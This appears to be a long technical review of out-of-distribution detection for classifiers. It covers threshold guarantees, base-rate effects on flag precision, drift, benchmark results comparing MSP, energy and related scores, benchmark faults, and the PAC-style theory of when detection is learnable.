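The detector misses an OOD input when the input's score is at least λ. How often this happens depends on the distribution of OOD scores, and the held-out ID scores contain no information about that distribution.

*Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) uses an example in which ID scores follow N(4, 1) and OOD scores follow N(0, 1). A threshold of 2.36 gives 5% false alarms and misses about 1% of OOD inputs. If the OOD scores followed N(3, 1) instead, the same threshold would miss 74% of them. The guarantee on false alarms would not change, because it depends only on the ID data.

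Magesh and colleagues state that no theoretical guarantee on detection is possible without prior information about the possible OOD distributions. For any detector that accepts some inputs, an OOD distribution could consist entirely of inputs that it accepts.

The false alarm guarantee holds even for a useless score. If the score is a random number unrelated to the input, the proof still applies and the detector flags 5% of ID inputs. But it also flags only 5% of OOD inputs and misses the other 95%. An energy score with the wrong sign would have the same guarantee and could miss even more OOD inputs.

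Real detectors can also miss many OOD inputs when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. Vishwakarma and colleagues cite miss rates of 60% to 96% on the OpenOOD benchmark. Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025), in *ASAT*, cite 32% to 91% with CIFAR-10 as the ID data.

Limiting misses requires some information about the OOD inputs, such as labelled examples. Vishwakarma and colleagues collect labels while the system is in use. At first, a human expert checks every input. The system uses the answers to estimate the miss rate at each possible threshold, adds a margin for uncertainty, and picks the lowest threshold at which the estimate plus the margin is within the allowed rate. From then on, the expert checks all flagged inputs and a small random sample of accepted ones, because the misses are among the accepted inputs.

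They prove that, with high probability, the miss rate stays within the limit as long as the ID and OOD distributions don't change. But the proof's margin shrinks slowly. With 1,000 candidate thresholds, a 5% limit on misses and a 10% chance of failure, their formula requires about 18,000 labelled OOD inputs before the expert can stop checking every input. If 1% of inputs are OOD, the expert would have to check about 1.8 million inputs first.

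Yamada and colleagues update the threshold and also retrain the score on the labelled inputs. Their guarantee also assumes that the distributions don't change. When the OOD data change, the miss rate can exceed the limit until the system adapts.

### How many flags are right?

If OOD inputs are rare, most of a detector's flags can be false even when its false-alarm rate is low. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs flags 5% of the 9,900 ID inputs, or 495. In Liu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the average FPR95 was 33% for energy and 51% for MSP, so energy would flag 67 of the 100 OOD inputs and MSP 49.

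| | Energy | MSP |
|---|---|---|
| ID inputs flagged | 495 | 495 |
| OOD inputs flagged | 67 | 49 |
| Share of flags that are right, 1% OOD | 12% | 9% |
| Share of flags that are right, 10% OOD | 60% | 52% |

An 18-percentage-point difference in FPR95 leads to only a three-point difference in the share of flags that are correct. Even if a detector caught all 100 OOD inputs, only 17% of its flags would be correct, because the 495 false alarms would remain. For half of energy's flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.7% while the detector still caught the same 67 OOD inputs. But lowering λ to reduce false alarms also makes the detector miss more OOD inputs.

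In general, the share of flags that are right is

π(1 − FPR) / (π(1 − FPR) + (1 − π)α)

where FPR is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts and α is the false alarm rate. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the same calculation to computer security. The example was a computer installation that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, a false alarm rate of one in a thousand would mean that only about 2% of its alarms were right. Axelsson expected that a security officer would soon learn to ignore such alarms.

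The share of flags that are right on a test set therefore can't be assumed to hold in a new setting. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports a detector whose flags were right 100% of the time on a dataset where all the items were actual positives, and 91% of the time on one where 82% were. On a third dataset, where 10.5% of the items were actual positives, 18.3% of the flags were right, far below the 95.5% average for the first two. The formula predicted 17.7%.

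The base rate also affects how much a difference between detectors matters. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), an ensemble for detecting AI-generated images had 9.4 times the false alarm rate of one of the single detectors. If 1% of images were AI-generated, 13% of the ensemble's flags would be correct, compared with 57% of the single detector's.

### When the ID data change

The false alarm guarantee no longer applies if later ID inputs aren't exchangeable with the held-out ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the guarantee "distribution-free but not distribution-shift-free". In the example with ID scores from N(4, 1), if their mean falls from 4 to 3.5, the false alarm rate rises from 5% to 13%. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) lists changes in the environment, operator behaviour and worn hardware as possible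 causes of such drift for robots that inspect industrial sites.

The overall false alarm rate can change when some classes become more common, even if the inputs within each class look the same as before. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* shows that a single threshold can give very different false alarm rates for different ID classes. Suppose the rate is 2% for one class and 8% for the other. If the two are equally common, the overall rate is 5%, but if the second class grows to 80% of inputs, it rises to 6.8%. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each predicted class, which makes the rates more even. At α = 0.05, the conformal rule then needs at least 19 held-out inputs for each class.

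Repeatedly resetting λ to the 5th percentile of recent scores to keep up with drift can make the detector miss more OOD inputs, because without labels one can't remove those inputs from the sample. Suppose 10% of inputs are OOD, with ID scores from N(4, 1) and OOD scores from N(0, 1). Nearly all of the lowest 5% of scores then belong to OOD inputs, so λ drops from 2.36, the 5th percentile of the ID scores, to about 0. The detector flags hardly any ID inputs, but it misses half of the OOD inputs instead of 1%.

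Some detectors also use their own decisions to update the score. Balachandran studied a type that stores the most OOD-looking inputs in a "dictionary" and gives later inputs a more OOD-like score if they resemble the stored ones. The detector stores a fixed fraction of every batch, so it stores some ID inputs even when a batch contains no OOD inputs. Similar ID inputs then get more OOD-like scores, which makes the detector more likely to store them too. When OOD inputs were rare and came in bursts, ID inputs eventually made up over 90% of the dictionary, and AUROC fell by an average of 16 percentage points. This feedback can't change the ranking by MSP or energy if the network stays fixed, because the logits don't depend on earlier inputs.

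Balachandran also proposes a safer way to update the threshold, called CDC. It starts from an upper estimate π_up of the OOD share and sets the threshold so that the detector flags at most a share α(1 − π_up) of all recent inputs, with an allowance for sampling error. ID inputs make up 1 − π of the stream, so

false alarm rate ≤ (share of all inputs flagged) / (1 − π) ≤ α(1 − π_up) / (1 − π)

This is at most α as long as π_up is at least π. The user can assume a maximum for π, or estimate it from unlabelled data under an extra assumption that they can't check with unlabelled data. In 1,695 test runs with substantial drift and a limit of 10%, CDC's false alarm rate averaged 4.2%. But in the median run, it caught only 67% as many OOD inputs as a threshold set on held-out test data known to be ID.

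### Two worlds that look the same

Balachandran proves that no method without labels can entirely avoid this cost. In the paper's definitions, a larger score means more OOD, FPR is the share of ID inputs flagged, and TPR is the share of OOD inputs flagged. Let P be the distribution of ID scores at training time, and let τ_B be the threshold that a share α of them exceed. Let Q be the distribution of the ID scores above τ_B. The theorem compares two worlds:

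- In world A, the ID scores have drifted from P to (1 − π)P + πQ, and there are no OOD inputs.
- In world B, the ID scores still follow P, but a share π of inputs are OOD, with scores from Q.

The stream of unlabelled scores has the same distribution in both worlds, and so do the ID scores saved from training. Any method without labels must therefore choose its threshold in the same way in both. The theorem says that every threshold with FPR ≤ α in world A has, in world B,

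TPR ≤ κ = α / (π + α(1 − π))

Therefore, if a method keeps its FPR at or below α in world A with probability at least 1 − β, its TPR in world B is at most κ with probability at least 1 − β.

The proof has two cases. If the threshold is below τ_B, its FPR in world A is at least π + α(1 − π), which is more than α. If the threshold is at or above τ_B, let q be the share of Q above it, which is the TPR in world B. A share αq of P also lies above the threshold, so the FPR in world A is (1 − π)αq + πq. This is at most α only if q ≤ κ.

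For example, take 1,000 inputs with α and π both at 10%. In world B, 90 of the 900 ID inputs score above τ_B, and so do all 100 OOD inputs. In world A, the corresponding 190 inputs are all ID, so the method may flag only the top 100 of them. Flagging the top 100 in world B would catch only about 53 of the 100 OOD inputs, because ID and OOD scores above τ_B have the same distribution. This matches κ = 0.526. At the same α, κ is 0.690 for π = 5% and 0.917 for π = 1%.

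The ceiling applies to a worst case in which OOD scores look exactly like the highest ID scores. Detection can be better when OOD inputs are easier to tell apart from ID inputs, and CDC exceeded κ in some of Balachandran's tests. As Balachandran acknowledges, CDC therefore isn't necessarily close to optimal on those data just because its median of 67% is close to the ceiling for π = 5%. The ceiling also applies only to methods that control false alarms under drift. A user who assumed that the ID data hadn't changed could keep the threshold at τ_B and catch every OOD input in world B. In world A, where that assumption is wrong, the false alarm rate would be 19% instead of 10%.

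## How do the scores compare in tests, and what do they miss?

No single score is best everywhere. In mostly independent tests, energy usually does better than MSP on far OOD data, while MSP often does as well or better on near OOD data and with some transformer networks. All the scores miss many OOD inputs that the classifier confidently assigns to a known class.

### The first tests of MSP

When Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed MSP, they tested it on images, text and speech. For each task they trained an ordinary classifier, gave it the ID test set together with data from another source, and computed the AUROC. These are some of their results:

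| ID data | OOD data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Scenes | 95% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | Scenes | 91% |
| Handwritten digits | Letters in printed typefaces | 85% |
| Film reviews | Product reviews | 95% |
| Posts from 15 newsgroups | Posts from 5 other newsgroups | 75% |
| Words in newspaper articles | Words in tweets | 80% |
| Words in newspaper articles | Words in blogs | 61% |
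| English speech | The same speech with background noise | 98–100% |
| English speech | Chinese speech | 85% |

Blogs are closer in style to newspapers than tweets are, so the 61% is an early example of near OOD data being harder.

As with random noise, the probabilities themselves were misleading, although they were useful for ranking inputs. The digit classifier gave printed letters an average top-class probability of 92%, though none of those predictions could be right. Misclassified CIFAR-10 photographs got an average of 80%.

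The paper's tests may have been slightly easier than they look. It describes the ID group once as all test examples and once as only the correctly classified ones, and the shares of ID images it lists for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 fit the second description better. Leaving out misclassified images raises the AUROC, because their MSP tends to be low, like that of OOD images.

### Four scores on the same networks

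For OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues ran about 40 methods under the same conditions. They trained three ResNet-18 networks for each of the smaller ID datasets and used one standard ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K. ImageNet-200 is a subset of ImageNet-1K with 200 classes. Where a method had settings to tune, they chose them on OOD validation images that were separate from the test images. The AUROC values were:

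| ID data and OOD group | MSP | ODIN | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 88.03% | 82.87% | 87.52% | 87.58% |
| CIFAR-100, near | 80.27% | 79.90% | 81.05% | 80.91% |
| ImageNet-200, near | 83.34% | 80.27% | 82.90% | 82.50% |
| ImageNet-1K, near | 76.02% | 74.75% | 76.46% | 75.89% |
| CIFAR-10, far | 90.73% | 87.96% | 91.10% | 91.21% |
| CIFAR-100, far | 77.76% | 79.28% | – | 79.77% |
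| ImageNet-200, far | 90.13% | 91.71% | 91.11% | 90.86% |
| ImageNet-1K, far | 85.23% | 89.47% | 89.57% | 89.47% |

On near OOD, MSP beats energy on three of the four ID datasets, by less than one point each. The 0.45-point difference on CIFAR-10 is no larger than the variation between training runs, but the 0.84-point difference on ImageNet-200 is much larger than that variation, so it is probably real. On far OOD, energy beats MSP on all four datasets, by 0.5 to 4.2 points.

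ODIN has the lowest value in every near-OOD row. Yixuan Li co-wrote the benchmark and the papers that introduced ODIN and the energy score, so the comparison isn't fully independent, but it hardly favours ODIN.

MSP with a calibrated temperature may be the best simple choice for near OOD. It had a higher AUROC than plain MSP in all eight comparisons. On near OOD, it also beat energy on CIFAR-10, ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K (77.14% against 75.89%), and the two nearly tied on CIFAR-100.

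Energy's advantage over MSP can look much larger in FPR95 than in AUROC, as it did in Liu and colleagues' own tests. In *Catalyst*, Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026) tested a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 on the same six OOD sets. Switching from MSP to energy cut the average FPR95 from 58.33% to 35.50% but raised AUROC only from 91.28% to 94.17%. All six sets contain scenes, textures or digits, so this result provides little evidence about new kinds of object.

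The same caution applies to *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, which seems to contradict the table. It tested 22 scores and found that energy and the maximum logit most consistently performed best on near OOD with a VGG-13, an older convolutional network. However, it drew its near, middle and far groups from almost the same six sets. Its near group contains the closest of these, several of which count as far OOD in the table. The study also left misclassified ID images out of its OOD comparisons. The two benchmarks are therefore compatible. Energy does well on scenes and textures, but its advantage mostly disappears on photographs of other objects.

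### How the number of classes matters

On far OOD, the maximum logit beats MSP by 0.4 points with the 10 classes of CIFAR-10, 1.0 point with 200 ImageNet classes and 4.3 points with 1,000. One likely reason, which Hendrycks and colleagues give, is that ordinary ID photographs often get a low MSP when many classes look alike.

More classes also seem to make detection harder. The benchmarks for ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K use the same OOD datasets, but all four scores are 5.5 to 7.3 points worse on near OOD with 1,000 classes, even though the network is larger. The networks differ in other ways too, so the number of classes may not explain the whole drop.

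### How training matters

Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors on eight OOD sets, using their 56 ResNet-50 networks, which differed only in training recipe. The sets included near OOD, far OOD, "extreme" OOD such as handwritten digits, and synthetic images that imitate problems such as sensor failures.

More accurate classifiers were better at OOD detection, as many researchers had assumed, but only up to about 76% accuracy, the level of the original ResNet-50 recipe. Above that, average AUROC fell slightly as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of only −0.08. Most of the networks below 76% had gone through adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network. This training lowers accuracy and shrinks the gaps between logits, and MSP did especially badly on these networks.

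Several of the more accurate networks used strong regularisation such as MixUp, which trains a network on blends of two images and their labels. Krumpl and colleagues found that this regularisation narrows the range of the largest logits, so the largest logits of ID and OOD images overlap more.

Label smoothing, another common part of newer recipes, also limits the logits. It lowers the target probability of the correct class from 1 to about 0.9 and spreads the rest over all the classes. With 1,000 classes, the loss is lowest when the correct logit exceeds every other logit by about 9.1, whereas ordinary cross-entropy keeps falling as the gap grows. This should bring the scores of clear ID images closer together. It hurts detection only if OOD images reach similar gaps, and we can't tell from the formula whether they do. Newer recipes often combine several such changes, so the effect of label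 smoothing alone is hard to isolate.

Data augmentation, which trains a network on altered copies of the images, has mixed effects on detection. Zhang and colleagues found that AugMix, which mixes several altered versions of an image, raised MSP's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K from 76.02% to 77.49%. RegMixup, a variant of MixUp, raised MSP's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-200 from 83.34% to 84.13%. But on the same network, it lowered the AUROC of ASH, a method that edits the network's features, from 82.38% to 79.38%.

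In Krumpl and colleagues' analysis, the type of OOD data accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC. The particular combination of network and detector accounted for another 21%, more than either the network or the detector alone. Testing detectors on one network therefore doesn't rank them reliably.

Pretraining on more images can improve detection a great deal, but sometimes because the network has already seen the test images. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested MSP with 54 networks. Those pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that contains ImageNet-1K, were much better at detecting images from a test set called ImageNet-OOD. Networks with almost the same ImageNet accuracy but other pretraining data did clearly worse. ImageNet-OOD is drawn from ImageNet-21K, so the networks pretrained on that collection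 had already trained on the supposedly unfamiliar images.

### How architecture matters

The clearest cases of MSP beating energy come from transformers. *TriScore* reports these AUROC values for networks trained on ImageNet, each averaged over near and far OOD:

| Network | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 80.63% | 83.02% | 82.68% |
| RegNet (convolutional) | 87.13% | 91.86% | 92.09% |
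| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 79.78% | 75.92% | 70.70% |
| Swin-T (transformer) | 81.53% | 80.23% | 77.27% |

Energy beats MSP by 2 and 5 points on the convolutional networks but loses by 9 and 4 points on the transformers.

This could happen because, at T = 1, the energy score is the largest logit plus −log MSP. The second term raises the scores of uncertain inputs, which are more often OOD. If many predictions are uncertain, this can cancel some of the information the largest logit gives about whether an input is OOD. Energy had a lower AUROC than the maximum logit on both transformers, which fits this explanation, but *TriScore* didn't test it.

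Which score is best depends on more than architecture. In Shijo and colleagues' tests, energy did better than MSP on a Swin Transformer and worse on a ResNet-50d, the reverse of the pattern here. They measured FPR95, and networks of the same general design can be trained quite differently.

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* tries to predict which score suits a network without collecting OOD data, using properties of the last layer such as how tightly each class's features cluster. After training on VGG-13 networks, the predictor shortlisted about eight scores for each ResNet-18. Choosing the best score from each shortlist, instead of always using the best fixed score, reduced the performance gap from the ideal choice by 55% to 80%. But on 47 ImageNet networks, random shortlists of the same size did about as well.

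### A classifier for apple leaves

Standard benchmarks may make both scores look better than they would be in a specialised application. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to sort photographs of apple leaves into four diseases and a healthy class. Its average accuracy across the five classes was 93.4%. The AUROC values were:

| OOD data | MSP | Energy | Energy after fine-tuning with outliers |
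|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 48.2% | 51.6% | 93.8% |
| Textures | 77.5% | 77.7% | 94.2% |
| Flowers | 41.5% | 40.4% | 95.2% |

Without fine-tuning, both scores were close to random guessing on cars, which a person could easily tell apart from leaves. They were worse than guessing on flowers, so a random flower usually got a higher score than a random apple leaf. In the paper's table, energy beat MSP by 3.4 points on cars, was almost the same on textures and did slightly worse on flowers, although the paper describes energy as a meaningful improvement.

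The paper's text also gives MSP an AUROC of 58% on flowers, which is poor too. Reversing a score with an AUROC of 41.5% would give 58.5%, so one of the two figures may have been calculated with the score's sign reversed.

The network's features contained more information than its logits. A score based on the distance to the five nearest training images in feature space reached an AUROC of 81% on flowers. Training five separate yes-or-no outputs instead of a softmax, without any OOD data, also raised the AUROC, to 75.1% on cars and 79.4% on flowers.

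### Editing the features before computing energy

Some of the strongest post-hoc methods edit the features in the layer before the logits, then compute the energy score as usual. ReAct caps unusually large features, ASH removes some features and rescales the rest, and SCALE rescales features without removing any. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Hassan and colleagues report that FPR95, averaged over four OOD sets, is 57.48% with ordinary energy, 30.77% with ReAct, 22.83% with ASH and 21.89% with SCALE.

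These gains are smaller on near OOD and depend on the network. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark on ImageNet-1K, ASH raised the energy score's AUROC from 89.47% to 95.74% on far OOD, but from 75.89% to 78.17% on near OOD. On the ViT-B/16 in *TriScore*, ASH reached only 52.38%, compared with 70.70% for the ordinary energy score.

The same method can improve detection in one test and worsen it in another. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues found that ASH lowered the far-OOD AUROC from 91.21% to 78.49%, while Hassan and colleagues found that it raised the average AUROC from 94.17% to 95.95%. Each group trained its own networks, and the two used different OOD sets and chose ASH's settings differently. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results.

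### Uncertainty between known classes

Li and colleagues argue that better scoring formulas can't fix the main problem. A classifier learns whatever distinguishes its own classes from one another. Its logits indicate which known class fits an input best and how clearly, but detection requires knowing whether the input belongs to any of them.

A detector can therefore flag an ID input because it is ambiguous, or accept an OOD input because the classifier is confident. Suppose an ID photograph shows objects from two classes and has logits (6, 6, 0). A photograph of an unknown object fits one class well and has logits (8, 0, 0). The MSPs are 0.50 and 0.999, and the energy scores are 6.7 and 8.0. The unknown object scores higher on both measures, so any threshold that accepts the ID photograph also accepts the unknown object.

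To test the first error, Li and colleagues used ImageNet photographs in which people had found objects from more than one class. These images are ID because they come from the same collection as the training data. Across five networks, the logit-based scores indicated much more uncertainty for them than for other ID images, and separated them from ImageNet-OOD images with an AUROC of only about 60%. A second high logit boosts the energy score, but not by enough to solve the problem.

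For the second error, they trained a small network on only two CIFAR-10 classes, automobiles and trucks, and then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to learn what a dog looks like, and it confidently classified many clear photographs of dogs as trucks. Its confidence for dogs overlapped almost completely with its confidence for real trucks.

Larger networks make similar mistakes. With ImageNet as the ID data, all the logit-based scores performed about as well as random guessing on images of striped textures. Li and colleagues also tested 14 networks on three OOD sets. The average FPR95 was 66.5% for MSP and above 60% for energy, the maximum logit and entropy.

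Li and colleagues then asked whether a better score could recover the missing information. They trained a linear classifier on the features of ID and OOD images, using labels that a real detector wouldn't have. With features from the largest network, a vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was still more than 5 points short of perfect. They call this remaining error irreducible, which is a little too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might separate the same features better. But the logits are computed from the features, so no score based on logits can recover information that the features lack.

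Detection fails for particular inputs for the reasons given in the critique, but the scores can still be useful. An AUROC of about 90% on far OOD data means that models are often less certain about unfamiliar inputs than about familiar ones. How often this happens depends on the data, and training doesn't guarantee that it will.

### Must a detector catch every unfamiliar input?

The best reply to the critique is that a practical detector may only need to catch inputs the classifier would get wrong. This reply builds on Jaeger and colleagues' argument that people usually care about wrong answers, whatever the cause. If an ambiguous ID photograph is likely to get the wrong label, flagging it is useful even though it isn't OOD.

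MSP is well suited to this goal. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, MSP and other scores based on class probabilities were the best at catching misclassified ID images, with both convolutional networks and transformers. In Krumpl and colleagues' tests, MSP reached an AUROC of 84.75% at this task. A score based on the nearest training examples in feature space reached only 63.15%, although it was good at OOD detection.

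ID inputs can also account for most of the mistakes. If a classifier gets 5% of ID inputs wrong and 1% of all inputs are OOD, then out of 10,000 inputs, it makes 495 mistakes on ID inputs and 100 on OOD inputs.

An early speech experiment shows how detecting unusual inputs differs from catching mistakes. Hendrycks and Gimpel added background noise to recordings, which raised one speech recogniser's error rate only from 29.69% to 30.43%. MSP often failed to detect the noisy recordings, with an AUROC of 68% for restaurant noise and 70% for car noise. These misses matter little if the aim is to catch mistakes. Hendrycks and Gimpel thought it could still be important to detect such inputs, and trained an extra module that reached AUROCs of 95% and 98%.

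The same reply applies to one of Li and colleagues' examples. They tested a language model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The OOD data were sentence pairs based on image captions, and the detector accepted at least 95% of them, whichever score it used. But the same three classes apply to these pairs, so accepting one is a mistake only if the model misclassifies it.

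The reply doesn't solve the problem with the dogs. Every label the network could give a dog is wrong, so a detector should flag it under either goal, but MSP and energy miss confident wrong answers. The reply also doesn't justify every flag on an ambiguous ID image. If a photograph shows both a desk and a laptop, either label may be acceptable, and flagging the image then wastes someone's time.

### Faults in the benchmarks

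Some OOD test sets contain objects from the ID classes. For tests with the CIFAR datasets, Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 overlapping images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365. For ImageNet, they included NINCO, a set of 5,879 images chosen by hand to exclude ID objects.

Even a small overlap between the ID and OOD test images limits how well a detector can score. If 10% of an OOD set shows ID objects that look just like the ID test images, a detector that ranks every other image perfectly would have an AUROC of 95% and an FPR95 of 9.5%. It could score higher only by rejecting images it should accept.

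Other faults make detection look too easy. Zhang and colleagues excluded the shrunken versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet because resizing had left obvious artefacts in the images. A detector can do well on such sets by responding to the artefacts instead of the unfamiliar content. Some of ODIN's best-known results come from these two sets, and Liu and colleagues' tests of the energy score included the shrunken LSUN images. In the first release of OpenOOD, the training outliers included classes that also appeared in the OOD test data, so methods that used those outliers had already been trained on some of the classes they were supposed to detect as unfamiliar.

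The same detector can also score differently on different benchmarks. For GRAM on a standard ImageNet ResNet-50, Zhang and colleagues report 61.70% on near OOD and 79.71% on far OOD. Krumpl and colleagues report an average close to 90% for GRAM over 56 networks and four groups of OOD data, and the original ResNet-50 scored slightly above that average. Even with perfect results on the other two groups, extreme and synthetic, Zhang and colleagues' average would be only 85%. The extra OOD data can't fully explain the difference, so the two teams probably computed the score differently.

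## What does it mean for out-of-distribution detection to be learnable?

OOD detection is learnable if some algorithm that trains only on ID data gets close to the lowest error achievable with its classifiers, for every pairing of ID and OOD distributions under consideration. Fang, Li and colleagues formalized this idea in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) and proved that detection often isn't learnable, even when ID and OOD inputs never overlap. In 2024, Fang and colleagues extended the theory from error rates to AUROC, which they call AUC.

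### Learning from a single distribution

Their definition adapts an older one, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. In PAC learning, an algorithm gets n labelled examples drawn independently from an unknown distribution and picks a classifier from a fixed set, the hypothesis space H. The test inputs come from the same distribution. H is learnable if, with enough examples, the algorithm very probably picks a classifier whose error is close to the lowest in H. The number of examples needed must not depend on the distribution.

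For two-way classifiers, the relevant measure is the VC dimension of H, the size of the largest set of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way. Suppose the inputs are numbers, and each classifier accepts the numbers in one interval and rejects all others. These classifiers can label any two points in all four ways. But they can't accept the outer two of three points and reject the middle one, because any interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one. The VC dimension is therefore 2.

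A finite VC dimension is enough for PAC learning, whatever the distribution. With enough examples, every classifier in H has a training error close to its true error, so the algorithm can pick the one with the lowest training error. A finite VC dimension is also necessary, as *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* states.

### The definition for OOD detection

In OOD detection, the training examples all come from P_ID, while a share π of the test inputs comes from P_OOD. A classifier h assigns each input to one of the K known classes or labels it "OOD". Let R_in(h) be its error rate on ID inputs, counting both wrong classes and false "OOD" labels, and let R_out(h) be the share of OOD inputs that it fails to label "OOD". Its error rate on the mixture is

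R_π(h) = (1 − π) R_in(h) + π R_out(h)

Fang and colleagues also let some mistakes count more than others. Unless stated otherwise, all mistakes in the examples below count equally and there is a single ID class, so a classifier only has to accept or reject each input.

An algorithm A turns a training set S of n ID examples into a classifier A(S) from H. OOD detection is learnable for H in a domain space if there are an algorithm A and a decreasing sequence ε(n) with limit 0 such that, for every domain in the space and every n,

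E_S [ R_π(A(S)) − inf_h R_π(h) ] ≤ ε(n)

E_S is the average over training sets, and inf_h R_π(h) is the lowest error that classifiers in H reach or approach. The difference in brackets is the excess error. As the training set grows, the algorithm's average excess error must shrink to zero at a rate that is the same for every domain.

A bound on the average excess error also limits how often the error is large. If the average is at most 0.01, the excess error can exceed 0.1 for at most 10% of training sets, because otherwise the average would be higher. Fang and colleagues use this argument to prove that their definition is equivalent to one in the usual PAC form. If π is zero in every domain, the definition becomes that of ordinary PAC learning.

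Learnability does not guarantee good detection. If H contains only one classifier, the algorithm always picks it and the excess error is zero, so detection is learnable even if that classifier accepts every OOD input. A learnability result is useful only if H also contains a good classifier for each domain.

The algorithm doesn't know π, the OOD share. Fang and colleagues treat π as part of the domain and focus on "prior-unknown" spaces, which include every π from 0 up to, but not including, 1 for each pair of ID and OOD distributions. The training data don't depend on π, so the same classifier has to handle every value. In Theorem 1, they prove by letting π approach 1 that learnability in such a space is equivalent to "strong learnability", which also covers π = 1. Only ID errors count at π = 0 and only OOD errors count at π = 1, so the algorithm must approach the lowest possible value of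 each.

### An input that could be either

Suppose P_ID is uniform on the points 1 and 2, P_OOD is uniform on the points 2 and 3, and H contains every classifier on these three points. A classifier should accept 1 and reject 3. Point 2 makes up half of the ID inputs and half of the OOD inputs, so a classifier that handles 1 and 3 correctly has a mixed error of π/2 if it accepts 2 and (1 − π)/2 if it rejects 2.

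| OOD share π | Error if 2 is accepted | Error if 2 is rejected | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

One classifier has no ID errors and another has no OOD errors, but no classifier achieves both. The better label for point 2 depends on whether π is below or above one half, and the training data contain no information about that. From a million examples, the algorithm would learn that half of the ID inputs are at 2, but not whether to label that point ID or OOD.

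Randomising doesn't make the problem learnable. If the algorithm accepts point 2 with probability q, its average excess error is (1 − q)/2 when π is 0 and approaches q/2 as π approaches 1. At least one of these is 0.25 or more, so no amount of ID data can bring the worst-case average excess error below 0.25.

An algorithm that knew π could avoid the problem in this example. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* uses a definition in which π is known, and points out that some overlapping domains then become learnable. If H contains a classifier with zero error for each domain (realizability), knowing π makes no difference to learnability.

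### The linear condition

The example violates what Fang and colleagues call the linear condition. For every domain and every π from 0 up to, but not including, 1, this condition requires

inf_h R_π(h) = (1 − π) inf_h R_in(h) + π inf_h R_out(h)

The left side can't be smaller than the right, because it uses a single classifier for both the ID and OOD errors, while on the right a different classifier can minimise each one. The two sides are equal exactly when, for any tolerance, H contains a classifier whose ID and OOD errors are both within that tolerance of the lowest possible in H. In the example, the right side is always 0, while the left side is 0.25 at π = 0.5.

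Plotting error against π shows why learnability requires this condition. Each classifier's mixed error is a straight line that starts at its ID error and ends at its OOD error. The lowest mixed error at each π lies on the lower edge of these lines, which bends wherever the best classifier changes. In the example, this edge rises from 0 to 0.25 and falls back to 0.

For a given n, let a_n and b_n be the algorithm's average ID and OOD errors over training sets. Neither depends on π, because the algorithm has no information about π. Its average mixed error is

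(1 − π) a_n + π b_n

which is also a straight line. If detection is learnable, these lines approach the lower edge at every π as n grows. Straight lines can only converge to another straight line, so the lower edge must be straight. Its ends are the lowest ID error and the lowest OOD error, and the equation for the line between them is the linear condition.

Theorem 2 shows that the linear condition is sufficient as well as necessary in the simplest case, a domain space with one pairing of distributions and every possible π. If the condition holds, then for each n some classifier comes within 2/n of both lowest errors, and an algorithm can output that classifier without using the training examples. If it fails, no algorithm can succeed, even one given both distributions, because π is still unknown.

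With more pairings, the algorithm must also identify which P_ID applies and work for different choices of P_OOD. The linear condition is still necessary but may no longer be sufficient.

### If ID and OOD inputs may overlap

The total space contains all domains, including those whose ID and OOD distributions overlap. By Theorem 4, detection isn't learnable in this space if H contains one classifier that labels some point x as ID and another that labels it as OOD.

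In the proof, every ID and OOD input is the same point x. One of the two classifiers accepts x and gives it the correct ID class, so the lowest ID error is 0. The other rejects x, so the lowest OOD error is also 0. On the mixture, accepting x gives an error of π and rejecting it gives an error of 1 − π. The lowest mixed error is the smaller of these errors, which is above 0 for every π strictly between 0 and 1, so the linear condition fails.

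This domain is artificial, since nobody would expect a detector to tell identical inputs apart. But the same argument applies to partial overlap. Fang and colleagues prove that a prior-unknown space isn't learnable if it contains any overlapping domain for which the lowest ID error and the lowest OOD error are each 0. Every classifier makes either ID errors or OOD errors in the region of overlap, so its error on the mixture is positive. They suggest that some near-OOD tasks may involve such overlap. The vans in both CIFAR-10's "automobile" class and CIFAR-100's "bus" class are a possible example.

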